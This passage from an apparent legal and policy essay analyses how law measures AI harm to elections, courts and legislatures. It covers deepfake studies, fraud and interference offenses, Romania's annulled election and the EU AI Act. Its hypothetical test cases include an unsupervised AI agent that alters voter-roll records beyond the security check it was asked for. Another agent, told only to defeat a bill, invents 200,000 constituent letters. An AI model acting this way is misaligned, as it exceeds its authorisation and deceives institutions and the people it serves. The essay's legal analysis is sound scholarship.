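In experiments in two countries, Carey and colleagues (2025) measured confidence in elections separately from the perceived legitimacy of past winners, the perceived frequency of fraud, and the number of seats people thought fraud had decided. A survey that asks only about confidence in elections will mix these up. The distinctions are useful because someone can believe that fraud is common and still accept that the right candidate won.

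A law can most reasonably protect an institution's trustworthiness. Officials can check whether a voter roll is accurate or a precedent exists, so a rule against corrupting voter rolls or inventing precedents would not depend on anyone's opinion. A law can also protect some acceptance of results, for example by requiring officials to certify a proper count, but it can't make the losing side satisfied.

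A law against lowering public trust would cover an accurate news report that a county lost 2,000 ballots as well as a fake recording of the county's election director. The accurate report should lower trust in the county, so liability would need to depend on falsehood rather than on loss of trust. Loss of trust is also hard to measure. In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose a severity score for AI harm to democracy but concede that it may miss the erosion of civic trust.

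### What happens when people see fakes

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and media broadly than to change how voters see a particular candidate. People might lose trust because they saw fakes, or because they know fakes exist and no longer believe real content.

The effects of seeing a fake video seem to be short-lived. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments in which fabricated videos made people dislike the politicians shown, even when viewers realized the videos were fake. Fact-checks reduced belief in the videos but didn't repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the dislike had faded by the end of the week, though, so a lasting loss of trust would presumably require people to keep seeing fakes. The experiments measured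 feelings about politicians, not about the institutions they serve in.

People seem to have seen few harmful deepfakes during Canada's 2025 election. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) ran a detector over 187,778 posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit and found that 5.9% of election-related images were deepfakes, but most were harmless or had nothing to do with politics. Harmful ones received 0.1% of all views on X. Exposure may have been greater in the 2026 American campaigns, which spent far more on AI-generated ads.

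### Dismissing true evidence as fake

People can be led to doubt real material without a deepfake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the conflict in Sudan, distinguishes deepfakes, which lead people to believe something false, from alleged deepfakes, which lead them to reject something true. In Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup. In January 2021, some supporters of Donald Trump suggested that a real video of him conceding the election was a deepfake. A concession can't help the losing side accept the result if they think it is fake.

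The liar's dividend that worries courts may also help politicians. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. None of the four was still in office or running for it. In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video of the remarks while others read a transcript.

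The researchers then randomly assigned the politician's response. In four experiments, some participants saw no response, while others saw a false claim that the story was fake. One version of the claim appealed to uncertainty by saying that nobody can tell what is true any more. The other appealed to loyalty by blaming the politician's opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into an index.

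The table gives the change in that index, in standard deviations, compared with no response.

| False claim that the story is fake | Text, February 2021 | Text, November 2022 | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to uncertainty | +0.19 | +0.24 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Appeal to loyalty | +0.15 | +0.21 | No significant effect | +0.14 |

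In the 2021 experiment, false claims of fakery meaningfully reduced opposition to the politician when the scandal was presented in text. About 44% of people who read the transcript and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false claim of fakery.

Politicians had much less success falsely denying a story when it was on video, probably because people found it harder to believe that a video had been faked. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) point out that this explanation assumes people believe what they see, which may be less true now. Between the two experiments in the table, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, and the second ended before convincing AI video was cheap and common. The protection that video offered in 2021 and 2022 may therefore have weakened. The wording of the denials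 may also have mattered, since politicians in the video condition claimed that the video was a deepfake, while those in the text condition only said that the story was untrue.

AI may strengthen this kind of lie less than the term "deepfake" suggests. In a separate experiment on text, calling a report misinformation worked better than apologizing and at least as well as a simple denial. Politicians could already deny things before AI, so to show that AI has increased the liar's dividend, researchers would need evidence that calling something a deepfake now works better than simply denying it.

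The false claims also did not generally reduce trust in the media, and their effect on belief in the scandal was mixed. Some participants may have supported the politician without believing the denial. The clearest damage is to accountability, because a politician can escape the consequences of a real scandal without any change in overall trust.

### Why long-run surveys can't settle the question

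Surveys over many years seem better suited to detecting a gradual loss of trust. In an April 2026 review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Paul Horwitz describes polls as showing trust in the institutions of civil society plummeting year after year. But the decline began before people used chatbots, and so did some of the false beliefs behind it. Claims that Biden won by fraud date from 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out.

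People's trust in elections also depends heavily on whether their party won the last one. Suppose two parties have equal numbers of supporters, and 80% of the winning party's supporters trust the count but only 40% of the losing party's do. The national figure is 60%. If the other party wins the next election, the two groups' figures swap and the national figure stays at 60%. Surveys of only one party's supporters would show trust halving or doubling for reasons unrelated to AI.

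If average public trust nationwide fell after 2022, the fall would coincide with the spread of chatbots, but also with rising prices, prosecutions of politicians and unpopular court rulings. To attribute part of the fall to AI, researchers would need to compare groups that differ in their exposure to AI but are otherwise alike, much as comparing prisoners with other litigants helped to explain the rise in lawsuits filed without lawyers. Experiments provide such groups, but they usually last minutes or days, while a slow decline might take a decade.

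### The argument that ordinary use is enough

All of these harms begin with someone making or alleging a fake. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2026) argue that institutions will decline even if nobody attacks them, because using AI as its makers intend weakens what institutions depend on. The two law professors call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field such as law or medicine, rather than a particular court or hospital, but they expect the damage to happen inside courts, agencies and universities.

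The essay starts from the premise that an institution lasts only if people inside and outside it believe in its purpose and competence. People form this belief through everyday dealings with one another, in roles that make clear who makes decisions and who is accountable for mistakes. This is a fairly standard view in sociology, and the essay supports it with a long line of research from Émile Durkheim and Max Weber onward.

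Hartzog and Silbey's next premise is that AI erodes expertise. They argue that an institution loses whether the AI's work is good or poor. Suppose a court uses a model to draft its routine orders. If the drafts are good, new clerks never learn to write one, and once the experienced clerks retire, nobody can spot a bad draft. If the drafts are poor, staff spend their time repairing them.

Some evidence supports this premise. Hartzog and Silbey cite a 2025 survey in which knowledge workers who used generative AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. They also cite reports that Elsa, an AI system at the US Food and Drug Administration, made up studies. But the survey relies on workers' own accounts of their effort, and putting less effort into a task is not the same as losing the skill. Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI rarely produces original ideas is already out of date, but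 the argument about clerks does not depend on it, because a highly capable model could leave the clerks even less practiced.

Hartzog and Silbey also argue that AI cuts short decision-making. They imagine a judge who imposes a sentence well above what the prosecutor asked for and explains only that an AI system calculated the best length. The defendant can't dispute the reasons because nobody can explain them, and no official has taken responsibility for them. A human official can also refuse to follow a bad rule. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who declined to report an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be a computer error.

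The evidence for this harm is serious, but most of it concerns a different kind of AI from the general-purpose models that SB 53 regulates. Hartzog and Silbey cite a Dutch fraud-prediction system that falsely accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud and left them without recourse. The case shows that a government can hand important decisions to software without giving people a way to challenge them, but it doesn't show how often officials would defer to a chatbot that can at least produce reasons, whether or not those reasons explain its answer.

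Hartzog and Silbey's last premise, that AI isolates people, has the weakest support. They argue that colleagues who consult a flattering machine instead of one another lose the habit of handling disagreement. In a study they cite of people who had received "workslop", AI output that creates more work than it saves, 54% came to see the colleague responsible as less creative and 42% as less trustworthy. That is evidence that people resent careless work, a problem an office could deal with by insisting on higher standards. The essay also relies on Robert Putnam's account of Americans withdrawing from community life, but Putnam dates its start to the 1960s.

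The essay's premises could all be partly true without the institutions collapsing. One of its main examples is the Department of Government Efficiency, which used AI to monitor federal employees and to combine data that agencies had kept separate. But the people running the department had set out to cut staff and override experts, so it is a poor test of how AI affects an office that wants to keep its experts.

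### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey never quite state the baseline against which they judge AI's effects. In the abstract reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he says the baseline seems to be institutions as they ought to work rather than as they do. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer must choose between an imperfect chatbot and no help, so comparing the chatbot with a good lawyer is little help in judging whether AI has left the tenant worse off. A court could become more useful to tenants even as its clerks lose expertise.

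Horwitz thinks this objection partly misses the point. On Horwitz's reading, Perlman wants an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey are closer to a precautionary approach, which makes sense if the damage would be catastrophic and irreversible. Horwitz questions whether AI is the cause, because staff at major institutions were already losing respect for hierarchy and settled roles before generative AI arrived. In 2020, for example, reporters at the New York Times revolted against the paper's opinion editor. Horwitz concludes that AI may be speeding up a decline that was already under way.

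The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* starts less pessimistically, grouping large language models with bureaucracies and markets as ways of reorganizing relations among people. Bureaucracies have done this both well and badly, so the comparison doesn't show which way language models will go.

The disagreement depends heavily on whether safeguards would last. Hartzog and Silbey discuss Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson's proposal to use AI in a bureaucracy only where a named human remains accountable, staff can verify that the system works, and its use does not undermine the bureaucracy's legitimacy. They reply that people under pressure to save time or money will become lax about such rules. That prediction is plausible, and a court could test it by recording how often clerks change a model's drafts over several years, planting errors in some of those drafts, and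 occasionally asking new clerks to write an order without the model. If clerks made fewer corrections over time and missed the planted errors, Hartzog and Silbey would have a much stronger case.

Even a proven decline of this sort would not come close to meeting SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. Drafting orders is not among the conduct the definition lists, nobody is injured, and five years of slowly worsening work is hard to call a single incident. Each clerk who used the model may also have acted lawfully and sensibly.

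### When the warning lowers trust

A law requiring developers or officials to disclose AI interference would produce warnings, which can also lower trust. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested this in two experiments in 2020. In the first, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real video and half saw a deepfake version. Within each group, about half also saw a short warning that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

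The warning didn't help participants tell the real video from the fake. Among those who saw the deepfake, it raised the share who thought the video was fake from 24.2% to 35.4%, but it also made people doubt the real one. The second experiment used a genuine 2002 clip of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising to protect abortion rights. All 1,925 participants knew Romney's party. Those who saw the warning were again more likely to think the clip was fake, and the warning also affected which policies they associated with Romney.

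General suspicion of this kind does more harm when fakes are rare. If deepfakes appeared at the Canadian rate, 59 of 1,000 election images would be fake and 941 would be real. A warning that made people 10 percentage points more likely to doubt any image would lead a typical viewer to doubt about 6 more fake images and 94 more real ones.

Better warnings may avoid this. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. The warning in the 2020 experiments gave no advice on how to recognize a deepfake, which may explain the different result. In the experiments PsyPost describes, media-literacy warnings had almost no effect either way.

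Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, studied how alarming coverage of disinformation in general, rather than AI, affects trust in democracy. In May 2022 they divided 1,790 Americans into three groups. One read an alarming article about disinformation, one read a balanced article that added evidence of its limited reach, and one read nothing. The alarming article made people less satisfied with the current state of democracy and more willing to restrict speech online. The effects were small, but participants had read only one short article.

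Neither article significantly changed support for democratic practices, including accepting election results unconditionally. So warnings may reduce goodwill toward an institution without making people less willing to accept its decisions. But one article is a weak test of that, and years of alarming coverage might have a larger effect.

Labels on political ads raise a similar problem. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, AI disclaimers in large type lowered viewers' trust in the ad, while many viewers missed disclaimers in small type. A noticeable label may therefore penalize a campaign that used AI to draw a factory along with one that used it to fabricate an opponent's words.

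Specific facts seem to counter election rumors better than general alarm does. In an experiment described in Scientific American, some participants read explanations of how officials keep elections secure. Belief in false statements was 10.6% among those who read only the explanations, compared with 19.5% in the control group. It was 12.3% among those who also read a warning about conspiracy theories, so the warning did not help and may have slightly weakened the explanations' effect.

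Suppose officials in the voter-roll case discovered the altered addresses two weeks before the election and restored them from a backup. Announcing the break-in might lower trust in a roll that was accurate again, while keeping quiet would look like a cover-up if a reporter found out. The best announcement would explain what the agent changed and how officials knew they had corrected every record. But they would have to finish checking 90,000 addresses before they could honestly say every record was correct, and by then people might already be voting.

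## How existing law describes injury to a public institution

Officials in the voter-roll case could explain the injury by pointing to the false lists and the eleven counties that could not vote on the day the law set, without surveying public trust. Courts and legislatures have described injuries like this for more than a century, mostly without counting deaths or setting a minimum loss in dollars. But this older law usually requires a person who meant to do wrong, so it fits some harms from AI poorly.

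### Defrauding the government

The Supreme Court ruled in Haas v. Henkel (1910) that a conspiracy to defraud the United States does not have to cost the government money. The case concerned an alleged scheme to profit from federal reports on the cotton crop. A statistician at the Department of Agriculture was to leak the figures to speculators before publication and to falsify one of the reports. The Court noted that such practices would destroy most of the reports' value to the public and "degrade the department in general estimation".

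The leading case on this offense, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hammerschmidt v. United States* (1924), confirmed that the government need not lose any money, but required that the means be dishonest. Thirteen people had conspired to distribute handbills urging men to refuse to register for military service. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that defrauding the government mainly means cheating it of money or property, but can also mean obstructing a lawful government function "by deceit, craft or trickery, or at least by means that are dishonest". The handbills openly told people to disobey the law, which is not fraud, so the Court reversed the convictions.

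Taft's test covers damage of any size to an office's ability to do its job. Using forged receipts to defeat a single tax audit could meet the test if two people planned it. SB 53 would not cover the same deceit unless it also met its conduct and severity requirements.

The offense is narrow in other ways. According to a U.S. Department of Justice manual for prosecutors, it requires an illegal agreement, criminal intent and an overt act (a step toward carrying out the plan). The agreement must be between at least two persons, and a volunteer and an AI agent are unlikely to count as two. The offense also protects only the federal government, so a county election office or a state legislature would need a similar state law.

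Deceiving the public may not be enough either. The government's lawyers in Hammerschmidt referred to circulars with "gross misstatements of fact", but the Court still treated the handbills as open defiance. A prosecutor would have a stronger case against a campaign that lied to a federal agency about who was paying for its fake personas than against one that lied only to voters.

### Tampering with evidence and records

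A separate federal law punishes anyone who "corruptly" obstructs, influences or impedes an official proceeding. Read on its own, that clause could cover almost any interference with a federal court or Congress. Prosecutors used it against many people who took part in the breach of the Capitol on January 6, 2021, including Joseph Fischer.

The Supreme Court narrowed the clause in June 2024 by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Fischer v. United States* (2024), a briefing for Congress, explains that prosecutors must now show damage, or attempted damage, to "the availability or integrity" of records, documents, objects or other things for use in the proceeding. The majority relied on the preceding clause, which bans altering, destroying or hiding such things. It also worried that a broader reading could expose activists and lobbyists to decades in prison. Justice Amy Coney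 Barrett, dissenting, thought Congress had meant the clause to be broad and that the word "corruptly" would protect people who lobby lawfully.

The narrower reading fits forged documents better than riots. The headnotes to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fischer v. United States* (2024) list creating false evidence as an example of a violation and describe the clause as also covering witness testimony and intangible information. Knowingly giving a federal court a deepfake recording would therefore be a fairly clear violation. Citing an invented precedent is a less clear case, because lawyers cite precedents as legal argument rather than as evidence. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* came closer to a violation when they submitted purported copies of opinions that did not exist, but a prosecutor would still have to prove a guilty state of mind.

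Proving that someone acted "corruptly" would be difficult in most cases of hallucinated citations. Courts have not settled what the word means, but one has described it as acting with "consciousness of wrongdoing", and a tenant who trusts a chatbot's citation is trying to win a case honestly. Appeals courts also require a nexus, meaning that the defendant must know the conduct is likely to affect a particular proceeding.

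The proceeding must also be federal and fairly formal. According to the Congressional Research Service, the joint session of Congress that certifies a presidential election qualifies. Voting at a polling place probably does not, and neither does a hearing in a state court.

### The UK's definition of interference

The UK's *National Security Act 2023* comes closer to a general definition of institutional harm. It created an offense of foreign interference, with a maximum sentence of 14 years, for conduct meant to have an "interference effect". One such effect is "affecting the exercise by any person of their public functions". Others include interfering with whether or how people use public services or take part in elections or legal proceedings. The definition therefore covers election offices, courts and legislatures without mentioning injuries or property.

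The conduct must also be a crime in its own right, involve coercion, or involve a misrepresentation that the person knows or intends to be false or misleading. The act defines misrepresentation to include lying about one's identity or purpose and presenting true information in a misleading way. A person can commit the offense by being reckless about the effect, which in English criminal law roughly means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk.

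The definition sets no minimum size for an effect, which can relate to a single instance. In principle, lying to one voter on behalf of a foreign state could be enough. The main limit on the offense is the "foreign power condition", which requires the conduct to be connected to a foreign state. The Attorney General must also approve any prosecution.

The foreign power condition is itself broad. Hall (2025), in *Report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation*, points out that it requires no contact with a foreign power, and warns that the offense could affect foreign policy work by think tanks and journalists. Hall's experience of terrorism law suggests that officials generally use their discretion over prosecutions well, but this is "limited comfort" to someone who wants to know whether their work is legal.

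Courts have had little chance to test the offense of foreign interference. In May 2026, an Old Bailey jury convicted two men of assisting a foreign intelligence service by gathering information on Hong Kong dissidents in Britain. The jury could not reach verdicts on charges of foreign interference, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *CPS secures convictions in Hong Kong unlawful surveillance case*. The case concerned surveillance of individuals, so the lack of a verdict gives little indication of how the offense would apply to an election.

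### The test cases under these offenses

None of the four test cases, as originally described, involves a federal institution or a foreign state. In the table, those facts are changed in the prosecutor's favor. For the two American offenses, the institution is federal. For the British one, the same events happen in the UK and the people responsible are working for a foreign state.

| Test case | Conspiracy to defraud the United States | Obstruction of an official proceeding | UK foreign interference |
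|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Arguable if the consultancy also deceives an agency | Unlikely: it tampers with nothing used in a formal proceeding | Likely: staff hide who is speaking in order to influence voters |
| Voter-roll | Unlikely: the volunteer has no human partner | Unlikely: the volunteer does not mean to damage any records | Doubtful: the volunteer asked only for a security check |
| Court-filings | Unlikely: most litigants have never met | Possible only for those who know the material is false | Possible only for those who know the material is false |
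| Constituent-letters | Arguable: the association deceives legislators about who is writing | Arguable if the letters enter the record of a formal hearing | Likely: the association invents the writers to influence legislators |

Only the unsupervised agent in the voter-roll case meets SB 53's conduct requirement, and the older offenses almost reverse these results. Under them, the lack of supervision helps the volunteer, who can say that the break-in was never part of the plan. In the persuasion and constituent-letters cases, people direct the model, and a prosecutor needs that human direction to charge foreign interference.

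### When a court can void an election

A court can void an election without deciding who was to blame, because voiding corrects the result without punishing anybody. But the court must decide how much went wrong. One approach is to compare the number of affected votes with the winning margin. Another is to ask whether the process was so tainted that the result should not stand, whoever would have won.

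An election case may depend on whether the court requires proof that an error could have changed the result or that it probably would have. Suppose the winner leads by 8,000 votes, and false addresses on the voter roll caused poll workers to turn away 9,000 eligible voters. Those voters could have changed the result. To prove that they probably would have, a challenger must show that more than 8,500 of them, or about 94%, probably supported the loser.

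Comparing the number of disputed ballots with the margin of victory works badly for persuasion, because a deceived voter still casts a valid ballot. With no disputed ballots to count, a judge in the persuasion case would have to estimate how many votes the personas had switched.

Romania's constitutional court took the other approach in December 2024. After ordering a recount of the first round of the presidential election, the court validated the result on December 2. Two days later, the president declassified intelligence about illegal interference in favor of one candidate, Călin Georgescu, according to Verfassungsblog (2024). On December 6, with the second round due on December 8, the court opened a new case under its duty to ensure that presidential elections follow the proper procedure and annulled the election the same day (Constitutional Court of Romania, 2024).

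The court objected to how the campaign was conducted, not to how the votes were counted. The European Audiovisual Observatory summarizes the court's main concerns as manipulation of votes and unequal opportunities for candidates. The court attributed the inequality to campaign financing and to the "non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence", which breached election law. A summary from the European Court of Human Rights adds that platforms' algorithms had aggressively promoted one candidate's messages, and that the candidate's material lacked the labels Romanian law requires on election advertising.

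This is a striking precedent for treating AI-assisted campaigning as damage to an election's procedure, but much weaker evidence of how AI models can affect voters. An algorithm that chooses which videos people see is a different technology from a frontier model that writes messages or holds conversations, and a candidate can break a labeling rule without persuading anyone.

The speed of the ruling is also open to criticism. The court changed its position within four days, relying on intelligence notes, and it opened and closed the case on the same day, which left almost no time to test that evidence or hear a reply. In *Authoritarianism*, the legal scholar Bogdan Iancu discusses the ruling in connection with "militant democracy", the idea that a democracy may restrict political freedom to defend itself. Canceling a vote to protect voters is an extreme example, since it also discarded the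 votes of people who had decided without seeing any of the disputed material.

A test based on taint could also reward sabotage. If undisclosed AI promotion were enough to void an election, a hostile government could use fake accounts to promote the candidate it wanted to stop, let investigators find them, and wait for a court to cancel the result. Courts could reduce that risk by requiring evidence that the interference reached many voters, even if they don't require proof that it changed the winner.

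Under a standard like Romania's, the election in the persuasion case would be a serious candidate for annulment, because 4,000 personas concealed who was campaigning. The election in the voter-roll case would be a weaker candidate if the postponed vote went ahead with corrected lists. The other two cases don't need an equivalent remedy, because an appeal court can reverse a ruling that relied on an invented precedent, and a legislature that learns it heard from fake constituents can vote on the levee bill again.

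### Public confidence as a reason for a rule

American courts also treat public confidence in elections as worth protecting. In *Purcell v. Gonzalez* (2006), the Supreme Court called it "essential to the functioning of our participatory democracy". The Court quoted that passage in *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026) to explain why federal courts should ordinarily not change election rules just before people vote. A late change could confuse voters, keep some at home and damage confidence in the result. *Bost* also cites *Crawford v. Marion County Election Board* (2008) on the integrity of the electoral process.

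A plausible danger to something everyone shares is enough to justify the rule against late changes, even without a survey showing that confidence has fallen. A legislature could give a similar reason for requiring AI political personas to disclose that they are AI, although free-speech law would limit any broader ban on election deepfakes.

A legislature can act against a harm because everybody suffers it, but a federal court generally can't hear a private lawsuit over such a shared harm, because the Constitution requires plaintiffs to have "standing", meaning a personal stake in the case. As Bost puts it, in a phrase borrowed from the late Justice Antonin Scalia, they have to be able to answer the question "What's it to you?"

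Suppose a fake recording convinces 2 million people that officials rigged a vote count that was actually accurate. Each of them has lost some confidence in elections, but none can point to a loss that the others don't share. Courts call this a generalized grievance. If one of them could sue, so could all the rest, and judges would be deciding broad political questions that the Constitution leaves mostly to elected officials. A state attorney general enforcing a statute is in a different position because they act for the public as a whole.

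### Who can sue over a damaged election

Candidates for office are now an exception to some of these rules. Illinois counts mail ballots that arrive up to two weeks after election day if voters send them in time. Representative Michael Bost argued that this breaks federal law, which sets a single election day. Lower courts dismissed his lawsuit for lack of standing. Bost had won the last election with 75% of the vote, so a few late ballots seemed unlikely to cost him his seat.

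The Supreme Court reversed in January 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, held that candidates can challenge the rules for counting votes in their own elections, whether or not those rules threaten to defeat them. "Win or lose, candidates suffer when the process departs from the law," Roberts wrote. In *Court holds that all candidates can challenge rules governing vote counting*, Evan Lee calls the opinion "surprisingly sweeping".

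One of Roberts's examples is a state that throws away a random 10% of ballots. In a race with 4,000,000 votes and a lead of 8,000, the state would discard 400,000 ballots and the lead would shrink to about 7,200, give or take several hundred. The same candidate would almost certainly win, so under a test based only on the result there would be no harm, even though one voter in ten had lost their vote. Roberts also thought judges are badly placed to predict election results, and that making candidates wait until they could prove a threat would delay lawsuits until the worst time, just before or after the vote.

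In the opinion, Roberts also wrote that when unlawful vote counting makes people doubt an election, they come to doubt the winner too, and that this loss of legitimacy is a concrete harm to the winner's reputation. Lost public confidence can therefore help support a candidate's lawsuit, even though it is too general to support a voter's.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, objected that voters suffer at least as much as candidates do when people stop believing election results, and that they all share an interest in a fair process. Barrett, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, agreed that Bost could sue, but only because his campaign was spending money to monitor late ballots. Roberts replied that under Barrett's approach, a candidate who paid poll watchers a penny could sue while one who used volunteers could not.

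Jackson makes the stronger argument about who is harmed, but the majority's rule is more useful because it lets at least one person challenge a defective count before the damage is done, without having to show who would have won.

The U.S. Supreme Court limited its ruling to rules that govern the counting of votes, so it does not cover a consultancy's fake personas. The losing candidate in the persuasion case could more easily sue over the false story, because damage to a person's reputation is a traditional legal injury. In the voter-roll case, a candidate might challenge a decision to count or reject ballots using the false lists, and a voter wrongly turned away would have an injury of their own. In the court-filings case, an opponent who spent $8,000 answering an invented precedent can claim a financial loss, but someone who merely thinks less of the court cannot.

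Legislators have a harder time establishing standing. Barrett cites Raines v. Byrd (1997) as a case in which the Court refused to create a special standing rule for them. A legislature suing as a body would be complaining about its own procedure rather than one member's disappointment, but it would still have to identify what it had lost. In the constituent-letters case, every member was free to vote either way and the clerk counted the votes correctly. Legislators routinely receive bad information, and a court might be reluctant to call that an injury. A model that altered the official record of the vote would injure the legislature much more clearly.

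### When nobody meant to cause the harm

The criminal offenses leave the largest gap when a model does something that nobody asked for. Suppose the trade association told its agent only to "get the levee bill defeated", and the agent invented 200,000 constituents on its own. The deceit is the same, but the association may not have known about it. The agent can't go to prison, and the association can't conspire with it because it isn't a person. Prosecutors would have to prove that someone at the association expected the fake letters or found out and let them continue.

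The UK offense covers recklessness, which closes part of this gap, but less than it first appears to. Recklessness about the effect on a legislature is enough. However, if the charge rests on a misrepresentation, the person must also have known or intended it to be false or misleading. A user who knows that an agent might lie, but not that it has, would have a reasonable defense.

Careless developers are even further from these offenses. A company that releases a legal research model knowing that 2% of its citations are invented, and prints that error rate on the first page of the manual, may leave courts to deal with thousands of fake precedents. It has been careless with the courts' time, but it has not deceived them, agreed with anyone to obstruct them, or tried to influence a case. Hall notes that the 2023 act applies to some people who "reasonably" ought to have known what they were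 involved in, but that standard concerns helping a foreign state, which the company has not done.

SB 53 can cover carelessness, because a developer may have to assess a foreseeable danger that it never wanted to create. But the law does not require developers to assess the danger of invented precedents. The EU's duties on platforms and developers also apply without proof that anyone meant to deceive. A private plaintiff suing for negligence would not have to prove intent either, but would have to show a personal loss and that this particular model caused it.

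Annulment depends less than any other remedy on someone being guilty. A court could void an election that an unsupervised agent had disrupted, even if nobody learned who started the agent or which company built the model. The public would then pay for a second election without the developer owing anything.

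## European rules and company frameworks that count harm to democratic processes

European Union law requires some AI developers to act before an election is harmed. The EU's AI Act, enacted in 2024, requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models create. The Act sets no minimum for casualties or financial loss. SB 53 also requires assessment in advance, but only of risks that could lead to mass casualties or enormous property loss. It therefore doesn't require a developer in California to assess whether its model could run the 4,000 personas in the persuasion case, but the AI Act probably does require this of a developer in Europe.

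### What counts as a systemic risk

The Act's term for these dangers is "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official page of definitions, treats any "risk" as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. According to the summary in *Systemic Risk (AI Definition)*, a risk is systemic if:

- it is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models;
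- it has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
- it can spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model.

The word "significant" does roughly the job that 50 casualties and $1 billion do in SB 53, but without a number.

The Act's *Recital 110*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, includes "any actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes" among systemic risks. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's rules. They guide courts in interpreting the law but don't impose duties themselves. "Democratic processes" plainly covers elections and would naturally cover a vote in a legislature, but it is harder to apply to a trial. The Act's first article gives a stronger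 basis for including courts because, in the copy kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory, it names both democracy and the rule of law among the things the Act protects.

The first condition could exclude more than it seems to. In a statement reprinted in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for developers read it as limiting the duties to risks from capabilities that match or exceed those of today's most advanced models. On that reading, the court-filings case might not involve a systemic risk, since older chatbots also invented precedents, probably more often. A model from 2023 could also have written most of the constituent letters. The opposing argument is that an ordinary fault in a chatbot used by half the lawyers in a country can do a great deal of damage, and the same recital says that systemic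 risk grows with a model's reach as well as its abilities.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, cites May 2026 estimates that three models exceed 10^26 operations and around fifteen fall between the two thresholds. By that count, the Act's systemic-risk duties would apply to about six times as many models as California's law. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. Without that designation, the duties would not cover the small Llama model that researchers made so persuasive, which SB 53 does not cover either.

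### How the code of practice works

The Act only briefly describes what a developer must do, so in July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code to fill in the detail, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Companies that don't sign the code have to show some other way that they comply with the Act. The code's opening objectives state that signing isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

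Every signatory must assess four risks, whatever its model is like. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. SB 53's conduct list has counterparts to the first three but not to harmful manipulation, which is the use of AI to change beliefs or behavior by improper means.

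If the developer in the persuasion case had signed the code, it would have to write a scenario of how manipulation might happen, such as a consultancy running fake personas in a close race. It would collect outside evidence, including research on AI persuasion and records of past incidents, and test its own model. From these it would estimate how likely and how severe the harm was, and decide whether the risk was acceptable. If not, it would add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The developer would have to do all this before putting the model on the market, and keep monitoring how people use it afterward.

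Signatories must also look for risks beyond the four. They list possible risks under broad headings that include fundamental rights and society as a whole, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) mentions harm to democratic processes as one of the code's examples. A developer would have to consider invented precedents at this stage, because the code tells signatories to take account of incidents involving similar models and suggests searching incident databases. A public database contains more than 2,300 court decisions about hallucinated material, so a developer would struggle to explain leaving the problem off its list. It could still conclude, on the narrow reading of systemic risk, that the problem doesn't belong there.

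The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can also influence the list, because signatories must consider relevant information that it sends them or publishes. If the office circulated evidence about fake constituents, signatories would have to consider it.

Samwald and colleagues also adopt a precautionary principle, particularly for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess. Coordinated personas are one such risk, and under the code the lack of experiments on them is a reason to examine them.

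### Incidents that developers must report

The code's reporting rules are narrower than its assessment rules. According to CSIS's summary, a "serious incident" includes death or serious harm to a person, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious cybersecurity breach, a violation of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Developers have two days to report an infrastructure disruption, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the rest.

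A single death can be enough to require a report, and a violation of rights counts even without physical injury. But the list of reportable harms doesn't include a disrupted election, a misled legislature or an overloaded court, so these are reportable only if they fit under another heading. If a fake recording convinced 2 million people that an accurate vote count was rigged, the developer might not have to report it, even though it should have considered that kind of manipulation beforehand.

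The table applies the code to the four test cases, assuming that they happen in the EU and that the developer has signed.

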